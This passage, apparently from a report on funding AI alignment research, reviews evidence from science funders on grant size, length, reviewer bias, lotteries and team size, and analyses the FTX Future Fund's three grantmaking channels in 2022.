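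Neither survey shows what scientists would do in practice. It is easy to say you would take more risks, and most scientists probably like to think they would. Myers and Tham's random draws remove part of this problem, because a tendency to sound bold should affect answers about small and large grants equally. Fast Grants had no such comparison and surveyed only people who had already chosen and received its kind of funding.

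Within alignment, the results of both surveys apply best to professors with mid-sized grants, such as many of those funded by the UK government's Alignment Project. The professors surveyed earned an average of $157,000 a year, of which grants paid only about $25,000, and already had $431,000 of research funding guaranteed over the next five years, so another grant would add to a fairly secure career. Many recipients of alignment micro-grants have no permanent post and use the money to pay their rent. The smallest hypothetical grant was also more than twice Manifund's average and about 30 times the average BlueDot rapid grant.

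Longer grants may encourage independent alignment researchers to take more risks, even if they don't have that effect on untenured professors. Independent researchers have no tenure review. Their deadline is the end of the grant, so a longer grant postpones it and may provide some of the security that tenure gives a professor. But those hoping for a job at an AI company will want results to show within a year, however long the grant lasts. A survey asking alignment grantees about hypothetical grants starting at $5,000 would help settle this and would cost very little.

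### How reviewers treat novelty and disagreement

If grant terms work mainly through selection, how reviewers choose matters a lot. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, gave each of them 15 of the 150 proposals at random, and hid everyone's names. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. To measure novelty, a librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

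Reviewers' scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel proposals received lower scores. A straight line fitted to the data gives an expected gap of 2.7 points between the least and most novel proposals, and most of that penalty came from the most novel fifth.

This result is weaker than it looks because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, but the proposals' novelty was not randomized. The estimate relies on 689 scores for which Boudreau and colleagues could adjust for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. They acknowledge that the most novel proposals may have been less promising.

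The random assignment gives much firmer evidence for another pattern, that reviewers are harsher on proposals close to their own field. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Scores were also very noisy, and differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation. Expert regrantors might likewise be tougher on ideas in their own area than a general panel would be. But the reviewers didn't know whose proposals they were reading, whereas a regrantor often knows the applicant personally, which could easily make them more lenient.

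Panels also let reviewers influence one another. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) examined one form of this influence, seeing how others scored a proposal. In two medical funding competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals online. They then saw scores from other reviewers, which were randomly varied to be higher or lower, and could revise their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

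The reviewers' comments suggest that this happened because people who saw lower scores looked for more weaknesses, while those who saw similar or higher scores wrote more about their confidence in their original judgement. Whether the other reviewers came from the same field apparently made no measurable difference, according to a summary of the study held by the Innovation Growth Lab. Gallo and Schmaling (2022) similarly found in *Peer review* that a proposal's risks predicted its score in mock reviews better than its strengths did.

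Suppose three reviewers give an unusual proposal scores of 10, 7 and 3, and each then sees the average of the other two scores. If reviewers move halfway towards a lower average but only a quarter of the way towards a higher one (these fractions are invented), the scores become 7.5, 6.75 and 4.4, and their average falls from 6.7 to 6.2. A proposal with three scores of 7 would keep its average of 7, so sharing scores widens the gap between the two proposals. It also removes the 10, which might have persuaded a panel to let one enthusiastic reviewer decide.

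Lane and colleagues kept all the reviewers anonymous and did not test live discussion, which might work differently because an enthusiastic reviewer can give reasons as well as a score. Still, a panel that wants to be able to fund a proposal with only one strong supporter should record everyone's scores before anyone sees the others'.

Scientists may be more comfortable with disagreement among reviewers than the usual funding procedures allow. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants to rank sets of four projects for funding. Each project came with 30 invented reviewer scores, chosen to separate the effect of the average score from that of disagreement, measured by the variance. The NIH ranks projects mainly by average score, so a researcher who agreed with that rule would ignore the variance.

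Researchers gave some weight to variance in reviewers' scores, but much more to the average. An increase of one standard deviation in the average score raised a project's chance of being picked by 18 percentage points, while the same increase in variance raised it by 1.8 points. Researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance. They showed no additional preference for projects that split reviewers into two opposing camps.

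This preference is mild, but it can change the ranking of proposals with similar average scores. One project in the experiment had an average score of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5, and another had an average of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3. Ranked by average alone, the more divisive project is around the 50th percentile and the other is at the 63rd. Under the researchers' preferences, the divisive project rises to the 63rd and the other falls to the 55th. When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed. About 10% changed when they used the preferences of researchers closer to the subject, who were more tolerant of disagreement.

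In another experiment by Carson and colleagues, 250 researchers chose four projects out of ten to fund and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop the project that divided reviewers more. When the budget grew instead, they did not use the extra money to add a divisive one. A funder that drops divisive projects after a budget cut may therefore not return to them when its budget recovers.

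Carson and colleagues found that very low scores hurt a project about as much as very high scores helped it, which seems to conflict with the findings of Lane and colleagues. A difference in the participants' task may explain this. Carson and colleagues' participants chose between other people's assessments, with all 30 scores in front of them, and had no score of their own to defend or reconsider. A funder might therefore get less cautious decisions by having one group score proposals separately and someone else decide what to do about the disagreements.

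None of this shows that divisive projects turn out better, and the money was hypothetical. People can be more cautious when their own reward is at stake. In *The Risk of Caution* (2022), Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues paid master's students to choose among hypothetical research projects, with rewards that favoured riskier choices. Most still chose safer projects over ones more likely to produce a large payoff. More risk-tolerant students funded more potential breakthroughs, which suggests that a funder looking for risky work should consider its regrantors' own tolerance for risk as well as the rules they follow.

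### Lotteries

When reviewers can't reliably tell good proposals apart, funders can choose among them by lottery. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has done this since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. According to the Academy, its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and those that pass enter the lottery, partly to keep the process simple and reduce assessors' work. Carnehl and colleagues' theoretical argument for picking at random when checking takes a lot of work would apply particularly well to grants this small.

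The lottery seems to have changed who applies. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%, and that one recent round drew more than 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before. About 60% have passed the quality check in each round since the lottery began, so quality doesn't appear to have declined during the trial, though it could have dropped at the very start. Applicants and winners have also become more ethnically diverse, the British Academy's chief executive said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

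By January 2025, more than 40 of the winners were independent researchers. That is encouraging for people without an institution, but it can't be credited to the lottery without a comparable figure from before the trial. Publicity about the change to a lottery may also have attracted some of the new applicants by itself.

According to the chief executive, rejected applicants also seem to accept the result more readily. Opinion was more divided in a trial that used a partial lottery to distribute money for improving research culture inside a university. Davies and Ingram (2025) report in *Sceptics and champions* that participants worried the method was unfair, blunt and a threat to quality.

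There are no results yet on whether lottery winners do riskier or better research. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028 to study longer-term outcomes, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025). A lottery is most useful for studying these outcomes because winners and losers have passed the same check and differ only by chance. In the 2025 round, the British Academy made 212 awards from 1,200 applications. If 60% passed the check again, about 500 acceptable applicants lost the draw and could serve as a comparison group. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 30% in the share of people who, say, start work in a new area.

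Such a comparison measures the effect of getting a small grant, not the effect of the grant's size. To measure the effect of size, a funder would also have to assign the amounts at random, for example by giving some winners £5,000 and others £20,000. An alignment funder with many acceptable applications for micro-grants could do this at little extra cost, as long as it kept track of the applicants it turned down.

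## Records of science funders

Science funders' records show what recipients published over many years with real money, while surveys cover only hypothetical grants. But the funders chose these recipients deliberately, so it is harder than in an experiment to separate the effects of the grants from the effects of how recipients were chosen. Most of the detailed studies come from biology and medicine, where indexers label each paper by subject and American researchers must state which grants paid for their work.

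### Funding people or projects

The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, pays for a particular project, and a panel decides whether to renew it when the funding ends. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, instead appoints scientists as "investigators" and lets them choose what to work on. In the early 1990s most appointments lasted five years. The first review was lenient, and HHMI gave two more years of funding to anyone whose appointment it didn't renew. These terms are close to the ones that encourage exploration in Manso's model.

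Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether HHMI's terms made a difference. They begin with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway, had strong results within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly had those results not come in time.

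Azoulay and colleagues tested whether HHMI's terms encourage such gambles by comparing 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended on other funders, especially the NIH. The HHMI group was stronger from the start: its members had already published an average of 8.5 articles in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

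Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each scientist's probability p of becoming an HHMI investigator from their highly cited articles, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They gave each prize winner a weight proportional to p/(1 − p), so a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person and one with a 10% chance counts as a ninth. They dropped four investigators with no comparable prize winner and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of appointment. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes fixed differences between the groups.

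| Articles per year | Effect of HHMI appointment, with weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | +39% | +19% |
| Top 25% by citations | +31% | +24% |
| Top 5% | +55% | +34% |
| Top 1% | +97% | +44% |

The effect is largest for the most cited articles, as expected if HHMI's terms encourage exploration. But the estimates are imprecise because there are so few investigators. The 95% confidence interval for the 97% increase runs from about 23% to 215%.

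Exploration should also produce more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted a "flop" whenever a scientist published an article that was cited less, for its age, than anything they had published before the appointment. After adjustment, HHMI investigators had about a third more flops than the prize winners. The unadjusted averages were almost identical, at about 3.5 flops per scientist in both groups, which weakens this evidence. The estimate for articles in the least cited quarter of the field was too imprecise to be useful.

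The evidence on changes of topic is similarly modest. Only 8.5% of the subject keywords on HHMI investigators' later articles had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, so most of the later keywords were new in both groups. HHMI investigators' keywords were also about 2.7% newer, which is roughly seven months given an average keyword age of about 23 years. The blog Nintil, which reviewed the study in detail, misreads the estimate as 0.027 years and calls it negligible.

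The timing of the effect may be more useful to funders than its size. The two groups published about equally well for three years after the appointments, and HHMI investigators did better only after four or five years. A funder that checked after two years would have concluded that the extra freedom had no effect.

Nintil's main objection is that weighting can't correct for how HHMI selects people. The characteristics in the model explain only about 16% of the variation in who became an investigator, while HHMI's judges studied each shortlisted nominee's record and plans in depth. Some prize winners with equally good records may have been lucky early on. Their output would fall back to normal while the exceptional scientists HHMI chose kept improving, and HHMI would seem to have caused the difference.

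Azoulay and colleagues anticipated parts of this objection. Similar juries had picked both groups, whose work was about equally novel before the appointments. Universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't just apply. A higher rate of flops would also be hard to explain by talent alone. Nintil answers that universities know what HHMI likes and will nominate adventurous people, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that the judges may have been good at spotting such people. HHMI's terms probably had some effect, but the 97% figure is a poor estimate of its size.

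Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show which of the terms mattered, because HHMI investigators had longer funding, more freedom, a gentler first review, better feedback and more money all at once. Azoulay and colleagues note that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The comparison is also dated, since it describes a typical R01 as lasting three years, based on grants from 1970 to 2002. Nintil points out that fewer than 10% of R01s now run for three years or less. HHMI also chose from a tiny elite, so its terms might do less for ordinary scientists.

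The NIH has a similar programme, the Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists five years of funding for a broad line of work. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 awards from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers. The Pioneers' papers were about as good as those of HHMI investigators and better than those of the award's finalists, who did better than similar scientists with R01s. But a Pioneer Award cost about twice as much as an average R01, and a random set of R01s with the same total budget would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more citations. R01s are therefore the better choice for a funder that wants the most citations for its money, though the Pioneer Award could suit one that wants a few exceptional papers.

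In an earlier evaluation, about 80% of the applicants whose Pioneer ideas the NIH turned down had pursued them at least partly, and 24% fully, using other grants or working without funding. Established scientists can often pay for a risky project out of a grant for something else, as Capecchi did, which limits how much the terms of any one grant can change their research. An independent alignment researcher living on a single micro-grant has no other budget to draw on.

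### Which grants the NIH renews

If reviewed project grants discourage risk, panels should be less willing to renew risky projects than safe ones. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 R01 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45%. It measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant had produced by the time of renewal.

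| Measure | A grant is riskier if | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Total gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are further apart | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | later papers cite its best example without citing that paper's references | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | its subjects are new to the researcher | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 15.2% |
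| Standing out | its subjects differ from those of similar grants | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The middle columns show the percentage-point difference in renewal rate from grants with intermediate risk. The last column shows the total gap as a share of the intermediate grants' renewal rate. For disruption, "tenth" refers to where a grant's most disruptive paper ranks among all medical papers published that year.

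The riskiest grants did worse on every measure. But the safest grants' advantage accounts for more than half of the gap in every row, so NIH panels seem to reward very safe work more than they punish large risks. The most disruptive grants did slightly better than the next most disruptive ones.

Some researchers proposed a change of direction in their original application and then carried it out. They faced about the same penalty at renewal as researchers who pivoted without having proposed it, even though the NIH had approved their plans.

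Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the medical literature within the previous three years. More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and the difference was about as large as the disadvantage for riskier grants. Controlling for novelty hardly changed that disadvantage.

One explanation is that panels have to show they support new ideas and can do so by choosing safe ones, such as a fashionable technique that everybody expects to work. Azoulay and Greenblatt also cite the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which was very new and rejected by many doctors but fairly simple to test. By contrast, Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, but they were judging untested ideas, whereas a renewal panel sees novel work that has already produced papers. Either way, treating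 novel alignment grants as risky could be misleading.

Funders may have good reasons to penalize risk. Scientists are often too optimistic about their own projects, so a stricter standard could screen out failures that would teach nobody anything. A public agency also has to show politicians steady results. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore looked for signs that the penalty was too large.

They reasoned that a funder should tolerate the most risk when it knows least about how valuable a project could be, because trying the project then provides the most information. The NIH did the reverse. On most measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the national academies, whose abilities reviewers already knew. It was also larger for more novel research, although this was clear only for pivoting and standing out. The riskier grants that were renewed later produced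 papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that panels had held them to a higher standard.

The patent result is suggestive at best. For extreme outcomes, it reverses once Azoulay and Greenblatt control for the first cycle's output. It also compares average grants, but the NIH would need to know about those near the renewal cutoff. A few outstanding risky grants could raise the average even if the NIH was right not to renew the risky ones that just missed.

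The whole study is also correlational, and Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only grants that the NIH had funded at least once. They think this makes the penalty look too small, since the riskiest ideas may never have got a first grant. But the penalty for pivoting may look too large, because a researcher who has changed subject may let the old grant lapse and apply for a new one, which would look like a failed renewal. In 2015 the NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications but only 16.1% of new ones, so changing direction could lower a researcher's chance of funding even if no reviewer minded it. In a 2023 essay for Brookings, Azoulay suggested that the NIH use its application records to study this, and run randomised trials of changes to peer review.

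### Many small grants or a few large ones

A funder with a fixed budget can also choose between a few large grants and many small ones. Fortin and Currie (*Big Science vs. Little Science*, 2013) studied 374 Canadian university researchers who received grants from the country's main science council in 2002. They modelled a researcher's impact as I = aFᵇ, where F is the funding and b measures the returns to scale. If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact, so splitting the money among more researchers produces more impact in total.

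| Estimated b | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to best article | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Highly cited articles | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Two half-sized grants produce 2 × 0.5⁰·⁴ = 1.52 times as many articles as one full-sized grant when b = 0.40, but only 0.91 times as many citations when b = 1.14. Seven of the 12 estimates of b are clearly below 1, but none of the three for total citations is, so the case for small grants depends on what the funder wants. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

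Smaller grants may also suit funders who want breakthroughs. Fortin and Currie estimated that doubling an average grant would bring 58% more citations to the researcher's best article. But that article would still have 14% fewer citations than the most-cited article from two researchers with average grants, because two researchers provide two chances of a hit. The two smaller grants would also produce 20% more highly cited articles.

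This method can show diminishing returns where there are none, because Fortin and Currie counted everything a researcher published, whoever paid for it. Suppose a professor would publish eight articles without the grant, and every $50,000 adds one more. A $100,000 grant brings the total to 10, and a $200,000 grant brings it to 12. Doubling the grant raises the total by only 20%, which gives b = 0.26, even though every dollar bought as much as the last.

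Their comparison of the same researchers over time avoids this problem. Researchers whose grants grew between 2002–2005 and 2006–2009 did not increase their output on average. That is better evidence that extra money achieved little, at least for professors who already had a salary and a laboratory.

A much larger Japanese study has a more serious version of the same weakness. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) analysed 182,810 grants in the life sciences and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. They defined "emerging keywords" as the 5% of subject terms whose use was growing fastest in a given year. To measure a grant category's effectiveness, they counted the emerging keywords in its recipients' papers over the next six years, added a bonus for keywords that later became very common, and divided by the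 money spent.

Recipients of larger grants generally used more emerging keywords, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year (roughly $45,000 at typical exchange rates of the time), produced the most per yen. This is partly an artifact of dividing by grant size. If a scientist would have used 20 emerging keywords anyway, a grant of 1 million yen that changed nothing would score 20 per million, while a grant of 50 million yen that doubled the number to 40 would score 0.8. Average output is more informative, and it did not always rise with grant size. Grants of 50 to 100 million yen produced no more emerging keywords than grants of 20 to 50 million, and fewer articles.

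Ohniwa and colleagues, who also cite a systematic review of this literature by Aagaard and co-authors, report that earlier studies found grants can be too small as well as too large. They add that researchers still disagree about whether to concentrate money on people with excellent records. Fortin and Currie also found hints of a lower limit, since impact seemed not to rise with funding until a grant reached about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but they had too little data to be sure.

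More money could also change what scientists attempt. *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) uses the doubling of the NIH's budget around the turn of the century, which raised the average R01 by about $40,000 a year, or 16%. Among 14,547 scientists, it compares recipients of a first R01 with similar scientists who had not yet received one, both before the budget grew and towards the end of its growth. With the larger budget, a first R01 led to 14% fewer papers over five years, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty than before. The effects were slightly larger after accounting for the size of each grant.

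Lerchenmueller found little sign that the decline was a selection effect, caused by funding weaker projects. It came mostly from the top fifth of scientists, who seem to have switched to safer research once money was easier to get. The professors Myers and Tham studied also leaned towards expanding existing projects when offered more money. But Lerchenmueller's two groups of recipients started their laboratories in different years, and other changes in science over that period could explain some of the difference.

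### Small and large teams

Large grants often pay for large teams, which may do different work from small ones. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analyzed about 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. They found that small teams, of three or fewer, more often introduced new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Small teams also drew more on older and less popular ideas, according to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

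The result depends on the disruption index, D, which Azoulay and Greenblatt also used. It is based on whether later papers that cite a work also cite its references. Suppose 100 papers cite a work, 80 of them also cite its references, and another 50 cite only the references. Then D = (20 − 80)/(20 + 80 + 50) = −0.4, which means the work mostly developed earlier research. If only 20 of the 100 had also cited the references, D would be +0.4, which would mean the work had largely replaced earlier research.

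In 2026 Huang and Xie challenged the finding, arguing that D depends mechanically on how many references a paper has. They proposed calculating the score for one reference at a time and averaging the results. On this measure, which they call oneD, large teams are more disruptive than small ones.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied that the average gives too much weight to obscure references. A reference's score can be negative only if more than half of the papers citing the new work also cite that reference. An obscure reference has too few citations for that, so it raises the average regardless of what the new work contributed. For example, a 1995 paper that extended a breakthrough in the physics of ultracold gases from rubidium to sodium scores −0.55 on D but +0.61 on oneD. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that D classifies as developing earlier work,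 oneD classifies 106 as disruptive.

Lin and colleagues then analysed 9.4 million articles. Among articles with the same number of references, those with several authors were more likely than those with one to be among the 5% that most strongly developed existing ideas, especially if they had ten or more authors. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it does not directly test whether small teams disrupt them, which would require looking at the most disruptive articles. Wu helped write both the original study and its defence, so an independent test would be welcome.

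The kind of work may determine the size of the team, rather than the reverse. If developing an established idea takes more people, giving the same project to a smaller team wouldn't make it more original. A fund that makes only micro-grants will mostly support very small teams, and probably more new directions as a result, but it will depend on others to develop the ones that work.

### Research with high fixed costs

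Some research can't be divided into small pieces. Fortin and Currie acknowledge the impact of "mega-projects" such as the Human Genome Project. Small grants would not have built the Large Hadron Collider either; Lerchenmueller puts its cost at $8bn.

Extending Fortin and Currie's formula shows how fixed costs change the best size for a grant. Suppose each project must spend f before it produces anything, and then produces output proportional to (F − f)ᵇ, where F is the size of the grant and b is below 1. A budget B pays for B/F projects, so total output is proportional to (B/F)(F − f)ᵇ, which is highest when F = f/(1 − b). If b is 0.5, the best grant is twice the fixed cost, or $2,000 for a project with fixed costs of $1,000 and $2m for one with fixed costs of $1m. Diminishing returns are a reason to avoid making grants much larger than a project needs, but they don't imply that all grants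 should be small.

In alignment, computing is often the largest fixed cost. Anthropic provides roughly $15,000 of computing a month for each outside fellow, or $60,000 over four months. If a project needed all $60,000 to produce anything useful, the best grant with b = 0.5 would be $120,000, well above the limit for a micro-grant. Theoretical work and experiments on small models need much less computing, so a field that relied on micro-grants would probably do too much of this research and too little on large models.

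Living costs also matter more for alignment grants than for the grants in these records. The Canadian and Japanese grants went to researchers whose universities already paid them. An independent researcher has to cover living costs whatever the size of the grant, and BlueDot's average rapid grant might cover only a few weeks of them. The evidence for small grants therefore applies best to people who already have a salary or savings, and to expenses such as a conference or some extra computing.

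### Judging results in a young field

Azoulay and Greenblatt's argument about uncertainty applies strongly to alignment, where many applicants have no track record and nobody knows which approaches will work. A funder that penalises risk could therefore lose a lot of useful information. But failure in the NIH's records usually means a paper that nobody cites, so these studies don't justify tolerating projects that could do harm.

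The studies would also be difficult to repeat in alignment because they rely heavily on citations. Even in biology, citations are an imperfect measure, since they favour well-known authors and failed projects often produce no paper to cite. Citations also take years to accumulate. HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, and by then the AI models that an alignment project studied would be long out of date.

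Citation counts have further problems as a measure of alignment research. AI companies keep some of their research private, and many independent researchers publish blog posts, which citation databases often miss. The field is also small enough for a grant to affect citation counts directly. A large training programme produces new researchers who are likely to cite their mentors, so the mentors' citations would rise even if their work had not improved. Most importantly, a paper can be highly cited without making any AI system safer.

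Expert ratings, like those in the Pioneer evaluation, would avoid some of these problems, provided the raters didn't know who had funded the work. Pivoting would be even easier to measure, since a funder would only have to compare what people worked on before and after a grant decision. It could do this within a year or two, both for the people it supported and for those it narrowly turned down. The comparison would show whether its grants help people change direction, but not whether the new direction is good.

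## One funder, three channels: the FTX Future Fund in 2022

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund ran regranting, an open call and staff-led grantmaking at the same time, with one small team and one set of aims. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of its money. The fund is the closest thing the field has to a controlled comparison of these forms of grantmaking. Comparing BlueDot with Coefficient Giving reveals little about the effect of a grant's form, because the two also differ in their staff, budgets and aims, a problem the Future Fund largely avoids.

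The fund set out to compare ways of giving money away. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) promised "bold and decisive tests" of them, and at least $100m of grants that year. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects through work on AI, pandemics, economic growth and several other areas. It had no specialist grantmakers for any of these areas, and hoped other people would find projects it had missed.

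### How the channels worked

Regranting began in late February with about 20 people and expanded to more than 100 in early April. Each regrantor had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend within six months, and the fund set aside over $100m for the program. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, usually within 72 hours. The fund also paid regrantors for their work, partly according to whether it later funded the projects they had started. This rewarded them for finding promising newcomers, but also for choosing projects the fund's staff would like.

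*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) told regrantors that the fund mainly wanted new things. The fund was less likely to approve money for the usual grantees of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. More than 50 other people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budgets of their own.

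The open call ran for three weeks, from 28 February to 21 March. The fund published a list of project ideas, advertised on Twitter and set no limit on how much people could request. According to Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, two people reviewed each application, and two or more outside experts also reviewed most of the funded ones. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69, or 4%. First reviewers scored 20% of applications at 6 out of 10 or higher, and the fund supported 18% of these, or about 61. Nearly 90% of funded applications therefore came from this high-scoring group.

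The fund did not consider staff-led grants a test of a new method. Beckstead had already done similar work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

### Where the money went

The table covers grants up to mid-June 2022, using figures from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). The means and percentages are calculated from the update's rounded totals, which include some investments in companies.

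| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31m | $27m | $73m |
| Mean grant | $185,000 | $391,000 | $2.9m |
| Under $50,000 | 110 (65%) | 6 (9%) | 3 (12%) |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 (28%) | 49 (71%) | 6 (24%) |
| $500,000 or more | 11 (7%) | 14 (20%) | 16 (64%) |
| AI grants | 60 (36%) | 15 (22%) | 1 (4%) |
| Money for AI | $11m (35%) | $5m (19%) | $5m (7%) |

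The median regrant was a micro-grant, the median open-call grant was mid-sized, and the median staff-led grant was large. Three grants made up more than half of the staff-led total, but the other 22 still averaged about $1.5m. By value, though, regranting was concentrated in 11 large grants, which took about three-quarters of the money, while the 110 micro-grants shared about $2m.

The fund's rules partly explain these differences. A regrantor with a budget of $100,000 couldn't make a large grant, while the open call encouraged people to propose projects that could eventually spend tens of millions of dollars a year. One would also expect the staff-led grants to be large, because a small team had a lot of money to give out and each grant took work to evaluate.

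Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and supplied about half of its AI money, although regranting accounted for less than a quarter of all its spending. Many of these grants, such as those of $42,600 to Andi Peng and $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research, supported one person for a few months. Regrantors also funded prizes and training, including up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. The largest regrant was $5m to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. If the fund classed this grant as AI, it made up almost half of regrantors' AI money.

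More than 20 regrants, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, paid university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. If 20 of these were AI grants, excluding them would reduce AI's share of regrants from 36% to 27%, not far above the open call's 22%. Much of regrantors' apparent preference for AI may therefore reflect how cheap it is to support a student for a summer.

The AI grants from the open call were larger, at about $330,000 on average, and often went to universities. The mathematician Lionel Levine and his group at Cornell got $1.5m for alignment theory. Two Berkeley professors, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, got $800,000 and $600,000 for research on learning human values and on deception by AI systems. The Berkeley grants probably came from the open call too, since they were not regrants and the staff's only AI grant was about $5m.

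Beckstead and colleagues did not identify that grant. The staff also gave large sums to organisations whose work includes field-building. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, got about $14m. Lightcone Infrastructure got $2m for work that included running LessWrong, a forum that hosts a lot of alignment research.

In AI, regranting favoured independent researchers and newcomers, while the open call favoured institutional research. It is harder to say which channel took more risk. Under the usual proxy, a first grant to an unknown student is risky, but so is $1.5m for a mathematics professor to work on alignment, a grant the fund said it might not otherwise have considered.

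### The fund's own verdict

The fund was most enthusiastic about regranting. Beckstead and colleagues thought they would not have known about most of the regrants otherwise, and that these were about as good as their other grants. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Because regrants were smaller on average, this implies less than a quarter as much time per grant.

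The open call was a disappointment. The fund had hoped to attract founders from outside its usual networks, such as technology entrepreneurs with an interest in existential risk, but most of the promising applications came from people already working in its areas or involved in effective altruism. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the fund wanted projects that would start small and grow if they worked. Reviewing took about twice as long as planned, and much of that time went to borderline cases.

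Staff-led grants made up more than half of the fund's spending. They met expectations, but the fund thought that other funders would have supported most of the best projects.

Beckstead and colleagues also estimated that about 80% of regranted money went to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that regranting mainly helped the fund find projects, and less often funded projects its staff would have turned down. But the figure is weighted by dollars, and micro-grants were only about 6% of the money, so it could be 80% even if the staff had doubts about all 110 of them.

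Speed seems to have made a difference in at least one case. A regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student, and recommended $175,000 for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over an offer from a law firm. A slower grant might have arrived too late. However, the fund picked this example to illustrate the benefits of speed and did not report how often speed mattered.

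### Problems with the comparison

The fund published its assessment on 1 July, about three months after expanding the regranting programme. By then it could judge how promising the recipients looked, but not what they had achieved. The people who assessed the programme had also designed it, though they said it was too early to tell whether the new projects and people would turn out well.

Most regrants were new to the fund, but this is also limited evidence about the effect of regranting, because the fund had asked regrantors for new things and discouraged grants to familiar organisations. An open call with the same instructions might have produced more unfamiliar projects too.

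The saving in staff time may have come from shifting work to the regrantors. One reader of the update asked whether the comparison included regrantors' time, and the fund did not answer. As an invented example, suppose staff spent one hour on each open-call application, or 1,700 hours in total. At half the time per dollar, regranting would have taken them about 980 hours. If the regrantors spent another 980 hours between them, or about six hours per grant, regranting would have taken as much time per dollar as the open call.

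Some regrantors spent a lot of time on their grants. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, ran its own competition with Future Fund money. Its team assessed more than 630 proposals and spent many hours on the 37 finalists. But a full comparison would also count the time outside experts spent helping with the open call and the time applicants spent writing more than 1,700 applications. Including that time could easily restore regranting's advantage.

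More than half the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their entire budgets and received more. The results therefore come from perhaps 50 active regrantors. The fund kept regrantors' names private, so outsiders can't tell whether the large number of AI grants reflects regranting in general or the interests of a few AI researchers.

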